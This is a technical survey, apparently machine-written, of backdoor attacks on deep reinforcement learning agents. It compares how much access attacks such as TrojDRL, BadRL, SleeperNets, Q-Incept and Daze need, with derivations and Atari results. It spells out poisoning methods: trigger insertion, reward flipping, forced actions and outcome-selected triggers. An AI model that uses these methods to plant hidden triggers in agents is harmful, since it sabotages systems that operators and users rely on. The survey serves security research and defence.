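# Attacker access levels in deep reinforcement learning backdoor attacks

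## The training loop and what a backdoor attacker wants

A backdoor attack tampers with a reinforcement learning agent's training so that the agent behaves normally until a chosen pattern appears in its observations, then takes an action the attacker picked in advance. Backdoors first appeared in image classifiers, which learn from a fixed collection of labelled examples. A reinforcement learning agent instead produces its own training data by acting, usually in a simulator, and learns from the rewards that follow. An attacker can therefore interfere in several places, including the agent's observations, its rewards, its actions and the simulator itself. *TrojDRL*, by Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues, gave the first demonstration against a modern deep reinforcement learning algorithm. Attacks published since then need very different amounts of access.

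### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a program, called the agent, to make a sequence of decisions. The agent acts in an environment, which in most research is a simulator of, for example, a video game, a robot or a stretch of motorway. At each step, the agent receives an observation of the environment's state s, chooses an action a, and receives a numerical reward r. The environment then moves to a new state s′, and the cycle repeats until the episode ends. The agent's policy π gives the probability π(a | s) of choosing action a in state s. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network computes these probabilities or the estimates used to derive them.

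*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024), a book-length survey, explains that an observation may be a partial or noisy view of the state, and that much of the theory treats the two as the same for simplicity. Papers on backdoors mostly do so too, writing s for both. The difference matters to an attacker, because painting a grey square in the corner of a game screen changes the observation but not the state of the game.

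The goal of training is a high return, which is the sum of the rewards with later ones counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, in an example of Murphy's, a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps counts as 0.86, and one that arrives after 17 steps as 0.84. The value V(s) of a state is the return the agent can expect from there if it follows its policy. The action value Q(s, a) is the return it can expect if it takes action a first and follows its policy afterwards. For the best possible policy, the Bellman equation links each action value to the ones that come next:

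Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ × (expected value of the best action in the next state)

Here R(s, a) is the immediate reward. An action with no immediate reward can still be the better choice because of the rewards that follow it. A reward that an attacker attaches to a single step must therefore outweigh any advantage the alternatives have in total discounted reward.

### How DQN and PPO use recorded experience

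Most of the attacks target one of two standard kinds of algorithm. Deep Q-networks, or DQN, learn action values. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network to estimate Q from the screens of Atari video games. After each step their program stores a record (s, a, r, s′) in a replay buffer, which holds the most recent million frames. It then draws 32 records at random, computes for each one a target

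y = r + γ × max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)

and moves the network's estimate of Q(s, a) towards y. (If the episode ended at that step, y is simply r.) Each field of the record has its own part in this. The reward enters y directly, s′ determines the estimate of the future, and the pair (s, a) determines which estimate moves. Whoever changes the stored a credits a different action with the outcome. Mnih and colleagues also replaced every positive reward with 1 and every negative one with −1 during training, so that one learning rate would suit all their games. A victim who does this will shrink an attacker's outsized reward back to ordinary size, if the attacker wrote it before that stage.

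Proximal policy optimization, or PPO, adjusts the policy directly. In the version that Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) set out in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, the current policy first acts for a fixed number of steps, often in several copies of the environment at once. For each recorded step the program then estimates the advantage, meaning how much better things went than the value estimate V had predicted:

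advantage = r_t + γr_{t+1} + … + γ^(T−t) V(s_T) − V(s_t)

where T marks the end of the recorded stretch. Actions with a positive advantage become more probable and actions with a negative one less so. The program makes several passes over the batch, with a limit on how much it can gain by shifting any probability in one round, and then collects a fresh batch with the new policy. Pseudocode in *Reusing Past Samples in Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) has the same two alternating phases, so the 2017 description still holds.

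PPO discards a tampered record after a few passes over one batch, while DQN can keep it in the replay buffer for a long time and reuse it in many updates.

### One training step, and where someone could interfere

Gymnasium's *Basic Usage* page documents a widely used programming interface for this loop. Calling `step(action)` executes an action and returns the next observation, the reward and two flags that indicate whether the episode has ended. The interface also supports wrappers, which change an environment's observations, rewards or actions without modifying the environment's own code. Wrappers ordinarily serve harmless purposes, such as rescaling actions, but an attacker could use one to tamper with what the agent observes, the rewards it receives or the actions it takes.

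Rathbun, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, give the name read access to the ability to observe an agent's rewards, and write access to the ability to alter them. The same pair of terms works for every other signal in the loop:

1. **Observation.** The simulator produces a state, and the agent's program receives an observation of it. Write access here lets an attacker insert a pattern into what the agent sees.
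2. **Action.** The policy assigns probabilities to the actions and the program picks one. Read access reveals the choice. Write access lets an attacker substitute another action before the simulator receives it.
3. **Transition.** The simulator executes the action and moves to the next state. Whoever wrote the simulator decides what an action actually does.
4. **Reward.** Many environments return the reward along with the next observation. MuJoCo and PyBullet, two common physics simulators for robotics, only receive actions and return states, and the victim's own code computes the reward. The developer of such a simulator may have neither read nor write access to it.
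5. **Storage.** The program saves the record in a replay buffer or a batch. An attacker with write access here can edit any field, and can first look at how the rest of the episode went.
6. **Update.** The learning algorithm computes new network weights from the records. Attacks on training data leave this stage alone, since write access to it would amount to owning the agent outright.

An attacker who tampers with any of the first four while the episode runs has inner-loop access, and one who edits the recorded episode before the update has outer-loop access. The effect of a change depends on where it is made as much as on its content. Swapping an action on its way to the simulator changes what happens in the game, while swapping the same action in storage changes only what the agent learns about a game that is already over.

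Sun, Huo and Huang (2020), in *Vulnerability-Aware Poisoning Mechanism for Online RL with Unknown Dynamics*, illustrate the separate signals with a recommender system, where the state is the user, the action is the recommended item and the reward is a click. An attacker could raise a teenager's recorded age, add a fake item to the recommendations, or fake a click. Faking clicks may require only a script and a user account, whereas changing someone's age requires access to the user data. They also note that, unlike someone poisoning an ordinary dataset, the attacker can change only the current round of data. The next round does not exist yet, and the agent will generate it with a policy that the tampering has already altered.

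### The attacker's two aims

The trigger is a pattern that the attacker inserts into the agent's observation to set off the hidden behaviour. In TrojDRL, it was a 3×3-pixel grey square in the top left corner of an Atari screen. If s is an ordinary state, δ(s) is the same state with the trigger in its observation, called a triggered state. The target action, a+, is the action the attacker wants the agent to take in every triggered state, however bad the consequences. The poisoning rate, β, is the share of training steps into which the attacker inserts the trigger. In *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, which introduced the Q-Incept attack, Rathbun, Oprea and Amato (2025) tested rates from 10% in a motorway-merging task down to 0.05% in the Atari game Breakout. A low rate makes the tampering harder to spot and disrupts less of the agent's training on its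 intended task, but gives the agent fewer chances to learn the backdoor.

The first aim is attack success. Write π′ for the policy that comes out of the poisoned training. The attack success rate, or ASR, is the average probability of the target action across triggered states:

ASR = average over states s of π′(a+ | δ(s))

To measure it, Rathbun, Amato and Oprea (2024), in *SleeperNets*, run an ordinary episode, add the trigger to every observation in it, and compute the probability of a+ each time. Because the states come from an undisturbed run, the test does not measure how the agent would behave in the different states it might reach by actually taking the target action many times in a row. Where actions are continuous, such as the torque on a robot's joint, an agent cannot be expected to match a+ exactly, so *Beware Untrusted Simulators* evaluates its Daze attack by the distance between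 the agent's action and a+ instead.

The second aim is stealth, in the sense that the poisoned agent should do its ordinary job as well as a clean one. If π is a policy from clean training with the same algorithm, the attacker wants a small value of

average over states s of | V_π′(s) − V_π(s) |

with both values computed in the original, untampered task. Experimenters usually report a simpler number, the benign return, which is the total reward that the poisoned agent earns from the start of an episode when no trigger appears. In the Q-Incept paper Rathbun and colleagues average both ASR and benign return over 100 episodes and five training runs. Benign return captures only one way of getting caught, though. A victim who goes through the recorded rewards line by line might find an attack that the final score conceals.

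Kiourti and colleagues also require that the trigger have almost no effect on a normally trained agent. This requirement works as a control, because without it a collapse in performance might come from a weakness that every agent has rather than from the backdoor.

### The altered task

The victim's task is a Markov decision process M = (S, A, R, T, γ), where S is the set of states, A is the set of actions, R is the reward function, T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a in state s leads to s′, and γ is the discount factor. The learning algorithm gets information about M only through the records. If an attacker alters the records according to a fixed rule, they become records of a different task, M′, and the algorithm optimizes for M′ instead.

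M′ contains all the old states plus a triggered copy of each. Where M would lead from s to s′ with probability T(s, a, s′), M′ leads to s′ with probability (1 − β)·T(s, a, s′) and to the triggered copy δ(s′) with probability β·T(s, a, s′). The attacker's access determines what happens after a triggered state. An attacker with write access to rewards creates a new reward function R′, and one who controls the simulator creates new transitions T′. In every case the agent learns as designed, seeking the highest return it can get in M′. The attacker must therefore design an M′ whose best policy takes a+ in the triggered states and matches a best policy for M in all the others.

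The idea predates its use for backdoors. In *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning*, Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020) studied an attacker who knows M and changes either its rewards or its transitions so that a chosen policy beats every other policy in the altered task by at least some margin. They measured performance by average reward per step, without discounting. They proved that, for an agent that plans in the altered task, changing the rewards can always achieve this, but changing the transitions sometimes cannot. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (2026) uses much the same test, requiring the target policy to be optimal under the altered rewards at every stage and in every state the learner can reach.

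A backdoor attacker has an advantage over these predecessors, because the unwanted behaviour is confined to states that the attacker invented. The theory therefore requires that triggered states never coincide with ordinary ones. If the trigger could appear without the attacker inserting it, the same observation would fall under two conflicting reward rules. Rathbun and colleagues note in the SleeperNets paper that, in practice, triggered states only need to be rare in the original task.

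Proofs about M′ concern its best policy, which training may not find. According to Murphy, methods that adjust the policy directly are only guaranteed to reach a local optimum, and Q-learning with a neural network may not converge. A well-designed M′ can therefore still yield a low ASR, so experiments matter as well as theorems.

### The two-path example

In the Q-Incept paper, Rathbun and colleagues use a decision problem small enough to solve by hand. The agent begins in a state named Start and has two actions.

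| Action in Start | What follows | Value when γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| a | The agent moves to "Prosper" and earns 1 on every later step | 9 |
| a+ | The episode ends with no reward | 0 |

The move to Prosper gives no reward, so the first reward arrives one step later and the value of a is γ + γ² + γ³ + … = γ/(1 − γ), which is 9 when γ = 0.9. The Bellman equation gives the same answer, since the value of being in Prosper is 1/(1 − γ) = 10 and discounting it by one step gives 9. Without interference, an agent will always choose a.

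The gap between the actions grows with the discount factor γ, from 1 at γ = 0.5 to 99 at γ = 0.99, and it has no limit as γ approaches 1. The rewards themselves stay between 0 and 1. These are the reward bounds, the smallest and largest rewards that the untampered task can give.

The example is a difficult case for the attacker because a+ forfeits all the reward at once. Many real target actions lose much less; a Breakout player can often stand still for several steps without harm. An attack that fails on the two paths may therefore work well in Breakout, but it cannot be guaranteed to work on every task. The test for each kind of access is whether an attacker who has it can make a+ the better choice in δ(Start), the triggered copy of Start, while a remains the better choice in Start itself.

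## Strong and weak attackers in the first classification

TrojDRL also introduced the terms "strong" and "weak" for attackers' level of access, which several later papers adopted. A strong attacker can change the agent's actions during training, while a weak one cannot. Kiourti and colleagues released the work in 2019 and published a revised version at the Design Automation Conference in 2020.

### What each attacker may change

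Kiourti and colleagues combined this distinction with one about the attacker's goal. In a targeted attack, the attacker wants the agent to take one particular action, a+, whenever it sees the trigger. In an untargeted attack, the attacker accepts any behaviour that ruins the agent's performance.

| Goal | Strong attacker changes | Weak attacker changes |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted | Observation, action, reward | Observation, reward |
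| Untargeted | Observation, action (set at random), reward | Observation, reward |

The change to the observation is the same in all four cases. For an ordinary screen s, the triggered screen is

δ(s) = (1 − m) ∘ s + m ∘ Δ

where ∘ multiplies pixel by pixel, m is a mask of zeros and ones, and Δ holds the trigger's pixel values. Where m is 0 the pixel stays as it was, and where m is 1 the trigger replaces it. For TrojDRL's grey square, m is 1 at nine pixels.

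The strong attacker either trains agents for other people or is a cloud provider on whose machines the victim runs the training. The weak attacker faces a victim who trains in a trusted setting and may monitor the process, so the attacker has to work from outside, for example by hacking the simulator. Kiourti and colleagues do not let either attacker change the learning algorithm or the network architecture. A dishonest cloud provider could change both, so the strong attacker has less power than this scenario would allow.

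### The targeted attack step by step

The victim uses A3C, which trains a policy network together with a network that estimates the value V of each state. As in PPO, actions with a positive advantage become more probable. Rewards lie between −1 and 1.

The attacker decides before training which steps to poison. In the main experiment these were 20,000 steps spread evenly over 80 million, or one in every 4,000. At each of them:

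1. The simulator produces a screen, and the attacker adds the trigger before the agent sees it.
2. The policy network picks an action, and the value network estimates V(δ(s)).
3. A strong attacker overrides the choice, with a+ at one poisoned step, some other action at the next, and so on in alternation. A weak attacker leaves the choice alone but looks at what it was.
4. The simulator executes the action and returns a reward. The attacker replaces it with +1 if the action was a+ and with −1 if it was anything else.
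5. At the end of a short stretch of play, the algorithm computes the advantages from the recorded rewards and updates both networks as usual.

The override in step 3 happens before execution, and the algorithm then treats the new action as the agent's own. The new action is therefore a forced action, and the record matches what happened in the game.

The published pseudocode does not quite match this description. Line 14 of the main routine calls the reward-changing function only when the action equals the target action, so the function's −1 branch would never run. In the text, however, Kiourti and colleagues explicitly say that other actions receive −1. An experiment supports the text, since the attack failed in Breakout when they left out the −1.

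A simplified calculation, which ignores all later rewards, helps to explain why the penalty matters. Suppose that a+ makes up a fraction f of the actions in triggered states. The value network will learn the average reward there:

V = f × 1 + (1 − f) × (−1) = 2f − 1

The advantage of a+ is then 1 − V = 2(1 − f), and the advantage of any other action is −1 − V = −2f. A strong attacker who alternates keeps f at one half, so a+ always has an advantage of +1 and the other actions −1. If the attacker instead forced a+ every time and rewarded it with +1, V would rise to 1 and the advantage would vanish. The agent would learn that triggered states have high value, but not that a+ is a good action in them. Even if the agent does try other actions, leaving their rewards unchanged narrows the gap between those rewards and the +1 for a+, since the game may reward those actions too.

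For a weak attacker, f is the agent's probability of choosing a+. An agent that picks among four actions at random starts with f = 0.25, which gives a+ an advantage of 1.5. But if the agent never tries a+, then f = 0 and V = −1. Every action it tries then has an advantage of zero, so training does not push it towards a+. The weak attacker thus depends on the agent's exploration, while the strong attacker can supply examples of a+ at will. Those examples change how often the agent experiences a+, but not what a+ is worth.

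### The untargeted attack

An untargeted attack deliberately uses the effect that would spoil a targeted one. The attacker replaces the agent's action with a random one and always rewards it with +1. The value network learns to assign high values to triggered states, the average action looks good in all of them, and the agent learns to act almost at random when the trigger is present.

The pseudocode has only one untargeted routine, and it overwrites actions. Kiourti and colleagues also list a weak version, but they report a single set of untargeted results, so their experiments cannot show what access to actions contributes to an untargeted attack. In principle, a weak version would need less access than the weak targeted attack, because every action earns the same +1 and the attacker would not have to read which one the agent chose.

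### Results on five Atari games

Kiourti and colleagues tested the attacks on Breakout, Qbert, Seaquest, Space Invaders and Crazy Climber. Poisoning 20,000 of 80 million states, or 0.025%, was enough for a targeted attack in every game. The agents took the target action 99% to 100% of the time when the trigger was present, and without it they scored about as well as normally trained agents. Untargeted attacks needed between 80,000 and 320,000 poisoned states, depending on the game.

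To measure the damage, the researchers started from a randomly chosen state and showed the trigger continuously until the agent lost a life. They counted the states this took and called that number the time to failure. The table gives the mean, with the standard deviation in brackets.

| Game | Strong targeted | Weak targeted | Untargeted | Clean agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 24 (15) | 27 (22) | 32 (22) | 822 (300) |
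| Qbert | 34 (26) | 35 (19) | 68 (43) | 570 (202) |
| Seaquest | 33 (6) | 40 (4) | 124 (43) | 274 (128) |
| Space Invaders | 75 (94) | 140 (93) | 102 (88) | 221 (257) |
| Crazy Climber | 423 (480) | 483 (450) | 446 (384) | 664 (479) |

In Breakout, about 20 states pass between hits of the ball, so the poisoned agents typically lost a life at the first or second ball they had to return. In Crazy Climber, the difference from a clean agent is small compared with the spread. The backdoor still worked there, because the poisoned agents gained no points before failing, while clean agents gained 13,870 on average.

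The schedule mattered as much as the number of poisoned steps. In Breakout, the same 20,000 steps failed to install the backdoor when the attacker concentrated them at the beginning, middle or end of training. Poisoning a million steps, or 1.25%, prevented the agent from learning the game. The strong and weak labels describe which signals an attacker can change but not for how long, so an attacker with a week's access to a month-long training run may be much less able to install a backdoor than either label suggests.

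These results showed that the attack was possible, but five Atari games were a narrow test. In the SleeperNets paper, Rathbun and colleagues returned to Breakout and Qbert, found both games highly susceptible to backdoors, and moved most of their effort to other tasks. In one of these, motorway merging, the weak attack reached an ASR of only 57%.

### How much access to actions added

The strong attack caused failure sooner in all five games, but mostly by very little. The difference was three states in Breakout and one in Qbert. In Space Invaders it was 65 states, but this is smaller than the standard deviations of 94 and 93. Seaquest is the exception, with a gap of seven states, which is larger than the standard deviations of six and four.

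The overlap does not prove that the two attacks were equally good, because a standard deviation describes how much individual trials vary, and the average of many trials can be far more precise. The strong attack came out ahead in all five games, which would happen about one time in 32 if access to actions made no difference, so there may be a small real effect. The points scored before failure are less consistent. In Qbert, agents gained 70 points under the strong attack and 658 under the weak one, compared with 7,890 for clean agents. In Seaquest, the weak attack did slightly more damage, with agents scoring 7 points under it and 10 under the strong attack.

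A stronger attacker also had little left to gain. Both attacks produced agents that took the target action almost every time, so the two agents must have played in much the same way while the trigger was on screen. Some of the difference in time to failure probably comes from the starting positions. The calculation above suggests that forced actions should help most when the agent rarely tries a+ by itself or when the attacker can poison very few steps. Neither problem seems to have been serious on these games at a poisoning rate of 0.025%. Kiourti and colleagues concluded that an attacker does not need access to actions in practice.

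Whether the attack was targeted or untargeted made a clearer difference, at least for detection. Neural Cleanse, a method developed for image classifiers, searches for a small pattern that pushes a network towards one output. On the Breakout agent with a targeted backdoor, it recovered a pattern close to the real trigger. On the untargeted agent, it returned four different patterns, one for each action, and none was the real trigger. Two other methods look for poisoned examples in the training data, which a victim who has outsourced training to a strong attacker does not have. A victim of the weak attack may have the data, but clustering the network's responses still failed to separate the poisoned states because there were so few of them.

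### What the labels conceal

Kiourti and colleagues describe the strong attack as white-box and the weak one as black-box. A white-box attacker can normally inspect the network and use its weights or gradients, but TrojDRL's strong attack does neither. The value estimates in its pseudocode are ones the victim's algorithm would compute anyway. The attacker needs access to the part of the training program that handles actions, but not to the network's internals.

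The weak attacker still has considerable power. They can write to the reward, which defines what the agent is trying to achieve, and they must be able to read the agent's action to know which reward to write. Hacking the simulator does not always provide this access. With MuJoCo or PyBullet, the victim's own code computes the reward, so someone who controlled the simulator completely would still not be a weak attacker in TrojDRL's sense.

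### BadRL

Cui, Han and colleagues, in *BadRL* (2023), kept the terms strong and weak but added requirements that neither term covers. They wanted to poison fewer steps by choosing the ones where a+ does the most harm, so they give each state an attack value:

attack value of s = Q(s, best action) − Q(s, a+)

Both action values are for the untampered task. The attacker poisons a state only if the state's attack value is among the highest seen so far. As in TrojDRL, a strong attacker alternates between forcing a+ and forcing another action, giving a positive reward for a+ and a negative reward of the same size for the other action. That size equals the smallest positive reward in the task.

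The attacker must practise on the victim's task beforehand to estimate Q. Cui and colleagues assume the attacker has unlimited access to a simulator of the clean environment, and suggest that someone targeting a self-driving car could collect data by driving in similar areas. BadRL also adjusts the trigger pattern so that the policy network's gradients on triggered states share as much information as possible with its gradients on clean states. This makes the backdoor easier to learn alongside the main task and harder to forget.

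Cui and colleagues call this a black-box attack because the attacker does not know the victim's learning algorithm or the exact task. Rathbun and colleagues object that training the Q-network requires full access to the task, which an attacker is unlikely to have if the task is proprietary. They also object that adapting the trigger requires access to the gradients of the agent's policy. The objection about gradients seems right. Whether the attacker needs the task itself depends on how good a substitute they can find. Anyone can obtain an exact copy of an Atari game, but even a rough copy of a company's private trading simulator may be unobtainable. The two papers' labels are therefore nearly reversed, since the attack described as black-box uses gradients and the one described as white-box does not.

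With this extra access, BadRL reached an ASR of 100% in Pong, Breakout, Qbert and Space Invaders while poisoning only 0.002% to 0.003% of training steps. At the same rates, TrojDRL reached 99% in Pong but only 27% in Breakout, 35% in Qbert and 16% in Space Invaders. This comparison does not show how much of the difference comes from BadRL's method and how much from its extra access. Extra access alone did not guarantee a high ASR, since a variant that tuned the trigger with a different objective, borrowed from attacks on trained models, reached only 0.43% in Breakout.

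Cui and colleagues also tested versions of their attack with some of the access removed. BadRL-S is the full attack. BadRL-W cannot override actions, while BadRL-M can but uses a hand-made trigger. They report that BadRL-W had a lower ASR, and explain that the agent's estimate of the advantage of a+ improves less efficiently without forced actions. This fits the idea that forced actions are most useful when poisoned steps are scarce.

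### Why access levels do not form a ladder

TrojDRL's "strong" attacker can do everything its "weak" attacker can and also change actions, so the two can be ranked by strength. But attackers can't all be ranked this way once BadRL's requirements are included.

| Attack | Writes observations and rewards | Writes actions | Practises on the task | Uses the policy's gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrojDRL, weak | Yes | No | No | No |
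| TrojDRL, strong | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| BadRL-W | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| BadRL-M | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| BadRL-S | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

One attacker clearly has more access than another if it has all the same abilities and at least one more. BadRL-S has more access than every other attack in the table, and TrojDRL's weak attack has less than every other. But BadRL-W and BadRL-M each have an ability that the other lacks, so neither ranks above the other. The same is true of BadRL-W and TrojDRL's strong attack, even though BadRL-W is labeled "weak". The attacks therefore form a partial order, in which some pairs are unranked.

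Whether one attacker has all of another's abilities affects what a result for one shows about the other. If an attack succeeds with a certain set of abilities, an attacker with those abilities and more can also carry it out by not using the extras. If a proof shows that no attack can succeed with a certain set, an attacker with only some of those abilities must also fail. Neither inference holds when each attacker lacks some of the other's abilities. For example, a success for BadRL-W would not show that TrojDRL's strong attacker could do the same.

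Later attacks add more pairs of attackers with no clear ranking. In the Daze attack, Rathbun and colleagues assume an attacker who can change the simulator's transitions but not the rewards, while TrojDRL's weak attacker can change the rewards but not the transitions. Vyas, Caron and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Training-time Poisoning*, classify attacks by the signals they modify, by whether the attacker knows the task's transition function, and by where the attacker breaks in, such as the training run, a software component or the finished model. Even with explicit categories, researchers can disagree about where an attack belongs. Vyas and colleagues record SleeperNets as requiring knowledge of the transition function, but its creators list no such requirement. The SleeperNets pseudocode takes the task as an input, but uses it only to let the agent play ordinary episodes.

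The access recorded in a single column of the table can also vary. In the Atari experiments, write access to observations covered the whole screen, but a robot may combine a camera image with readings from other sensors. *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026) considers attackers who can alter only some of these inputs, and tests printed triggers on a real TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot. An attacker with access to one input may be unable to change the others. For example, someone who can only place a printed pattern in front of the camera has no way to change the other sensors' readings.

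## Access to observations only

An attacker with write access only to observations can insert the trigger into the agent's input, but cannot change the rewards, the actions or the simulator's transitions. TrojDRL's weak attacker has the same access, except that it can also rewrite rewards.

### Why the best policy ignores the trigger

Suppose that the attacker inserts the trigger at random into a share β of the steps, before the agent chooses its action. The simulator still holds the ordinary state s, so it responds to each action as it would have done anyway. Rathbun and colleagues use the same transition rule for SleeperNets, but add changed rewards. If V′(x) is the value of the best action in a state x of the altered task M′, the Bellman equation for an ordinary state is

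Q′(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ × average over s′ of ((1 − β)·V′(s′) + β·V′(δ(s′)))

In the triggered state δ(s), action a earns the same reward and leads to the same next states with the same probabilities. The right-hand side is therefore identical, which means that

Q′(δ(s), a) = Q′(s, a) for every action a.

It follows that V′(δ(s′)) equals V′(s′), so the expression in the outer brackets reduces to V′(s′) and β drops out. This leaves the Bellman equation of the untampered task, which has only one solution when γ is below 1. Each action therefore has the same value in δ(s) as it had in s before the attack.

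In the two-path example, a is still worth 9 in δ(Start) and a+ is still worth 0, whatever the poisoning rate. An agent that picks between the two actions at random averages a return of 4.5 from δ(Start), so a has an advantage of 4.5 and a+ an advantage of −4.5. Every triggered step therefore trains the agent away from the target action, and inserting the trigger more often hurts the attacker further.

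A policy that switches to a+ when the trigger appears can still be optimal if a+ is exactly as good as the best alternative, but the rewards give the agent no reason to learn that policy. In the Daze paper, Rathbun and colleagues prove a similar result as a step towards their own guarantee. They show that if the random actions are removed from their altered task, at least one optimal policy behaves identically in s and δ(s).

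They also state that TrojDRL, SleeperNets and Q-Incept would fail without access to rewards. The derivation supports this for TrojDRL's weak attack and for SleeperNets, which randomly chooses the steps to poison. It does not cover Q-Incept, which also rewrites stored actions.

An exception arises when the attacker knows something that the agent does not. Suppose an agent plays a card game against an opponent whose hand it cannot see. During training, an attacker who can see the hand could show the trigger only when a+ is about to win. The trigger would then be useful information, and the best policy would follow it. After training, the attacker could show the trigger at any time. This attacker writes only to observations but needs read access to a part of the state that the agent's observation leaves out.

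### Inserting the trigger after the outcome is known

An attacker with outer-loop access can get the same effect without predicting anything, because the recorded episode already contains the outcome. In 2020, Sun and colleagues treated changes to the stored states as a distinct kind of poisoning, although they were not studying backdoors.

A made-up variant of the two-path example illustrates how this could work. Suppose a+ gives a reward of 20 with probability 0.3 and nothing otherwise, and the episode ends either way. Its average value is 6, so an untampered agent still prefers a, which is worth 9. The attacker searches the records for visits to Start in which the agent took a+ and received the 20, and inserts the trigger only in those visits.

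| Action | Value in Start, no attack | Average in the selected records |
|---|---|---|
| a | 9 | No records |
| a+ | 6 | 20 |

In the learner's data, a+ always yields 20 when the trigger is present. A DQN agent has no triggered records of a, but its network will probably carry over an estimate near 9 from Start, so it will rank a+ higher. With PPO, the attacker should also add the trigger to some records of a, for the same reason that TrojDRL's strong attacker alternates between actions. With equal numbers of triggered records for each action, the expected value is 14.5, so the advantage is 5.5 for a+ and −5.5 for a.

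The attacker has not changed any rewards, actions or transitions. The earlier derivation fails because the presence of the trigger now depends on what happened after the agent acted.

This method depends on the agent trying a+ and getting lucky. If exploration leads the agent to take a+ on 5% of its visits to Start, only 1.5% of visits will supply a usable record. Luck that comes several steps later can raise PPO's advantage for a+ but not DQN's target. Removing the wins from the ordinary records also makes a+ look worse than it is when the trigger is absent. This is harmless here, but it could hurt the agent's performance in states where a+ is the right choice.

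Selection cannot work in the original two-path example. Every record of a+ in Start has a return of 0 and every record of a has a return of 9, so there are no lucky cases to select. The attacker could mark only the records of a+, leaving the learner without direct evidence about a in δ(Start). If the learner's table of values started at zero, the two actions would then tie, and the agent would still have no reason to favour a+. In general, selection can make a+ look no better than its best recorded outcome.

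An experiment with Q-Vanilla, a version of Q-Incept, provides indirect evidence on this. Rathbun and colleagues tested it on CAGE-2, a simulated network-defense task. Q-Vanilla chose steps by their estimated value and changed their rewards but not their actions. Its ASR stayed below 5%, compared with 93% for the full attack, even though it had more access than an attacker who only edits observations. However, it selected actions with unusually high or low estimated values, not lucky outcomes of a+, so it did not directly test the method described here.

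### Associations that a network may learn anyway

The derivation concerns the true values of actions, but a network trained for a finite time only estimates them. A table can store separate values for s and δ(s), whereas a network computes both with the same weights it uses for every other observation. *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a 2022 paper on a different kind of attack, attributes the power of observation attacks mainly to this weakness of neural networks.

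An attacker might exploit it by inserting the trigger only in states where a+ is already the best action. During training, the agent would then never encounter δ(s) for a state s where a+ is harmful, so the best policy for M′ could take any action there. The agent's behavior in such a state after deployment would depend on whether its network had learned to choose actions based on the game or the trigger.

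Kalra, Datta and colleagues (2025) showed in *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies* that a network can learn to respond to the trigger. Behavioural cloning trains a network to copy recorded decisions, without any rewards. Their recordings came from a car-racing game with five actions. They added a 3×3-pixel red patch to some of the frames in which the demonstrator had chosen "gas", and left the recorded actions unchanged. Marking 5% of those frames, or 2.31% of the whole dataset, was enough to make the network choose "gas" almost every time the patch appeared. Over ten training runs, the network chose "gas" on 96% of frames with the patch and 31% of frames without it, while the average score fell only from 841 to 839.

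Reinforcement learning favours such a shortcut less than behavioural cloning does. A cloning network improves whenever it predicts the demonstrator's choice more confidently, and the patch predicts that choice perfectly. A reinforcement learning agent moves towards a+ only while a+ brings a better return than expected. Once it reliably takes a+ in the marked states, most of the training pressure towards a+ disappears, whether or not its network uses the trigger. The attack on behavioural cloning therefore makes an online version plausible but does not show that it would work.

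An attacker can also calculate which changes to the observations would mislead the network. *Execute Order 66* (2022) describes an attacker who slightly alters a small share of the training observations and has no control over the rewards or the policy. But the attacker must be able to read the agent's network parameters, which are used to optimize the altered images step by step against a loss that represents the attacker's goal. One trigger is a watermark over the agent's observation.

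This attack casts doubt on the claim by Rathbun and colleagues that Daze is the first and only backdoor attack on deep reinforcement learning that does not need rewards. *Execute Order 66* described an attack that needs no write access to rewards four years earlier. Daze does have the advantage that its attacker needs no access to the network's parameters, and it comes with a proof about the best policy.

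### Adversarial Cheap Talk

Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Cheap Talk*, deliberately gave their attacker very little access. "Cheap talk" is a term from economics for messages that cost nothing to send and do not directly affect anyone's payoff. Real examples might include tags on items in a recommender system, or orders in a financial market at prices too far from the current one to be filled. The attacker works under these restrictions:

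- They append a message m = f(s) to the observation, but cannot hide or alter the rest of it.
- The message has no effect on rewards or transitions.
- The function f is deterministic and stays fixed for the whole of the agent's training.
- The attacker cannot see the agent's actions or network parameters.

The message is uninformative because it depends only on a state that the agent can already see. Lu and colleagues prove that it cannot affect an agent that stores its policy in a table and starts with the same action probabilities for every message. Each state always arrives with the same message, so the agent uses one row of its table per state. A different f would change which rows the agent uses, but the updates to them would be identical throughout training. Lu and colleagues also prove that any agent guaranteed to find an optimal policy in ordinary tasks will still find one here, with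 the same return, although the messages may slow it down. Any lasting harm must therefore come from the way the agent approximates its policy or values.

To find harmful messages, Lu and colleagues used evolution strategies, a method that tries many random variations of a program and moves towards the ones that score best. For each variation of f, they trained a new PPO agent from scratch and measured how badly it did. In Cartpole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, this meant training more than eight million agents, which took two hours on four graphics processors. The attacker never sees the real victim's parameters, but needs a copy of the task and a good idea of how the victim will train. The published tests used newly initialized agents trained with the same method, so they do not show how well the messages would work against agents trained with a different method.

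The messages were only two numbers long in Cartpole and Pendulum (a pole swing-up task) and four numbers long in Reacher (a robot arm task). Agents that received the harmful messages learned much less well than those that received random numbers or zeros. In Cartpole, the researchers found that what the network learned from early parts of an episode interfered with what it learned from later parts. When they optimized the messages to help the agent, the updates reinforced one another and the agent learned faster.

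The attack did much more damage when Lu and colleagues relaxed the restrictions and let the attacker add numbers to the agent's existing inputs, because the attacker could then make different states look alike and so change which policy was best. A backdoor trigger that covers important parts of the screen could do the same, which is why the derivation above assumes that δ(s) still identifies s.

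### Control after training

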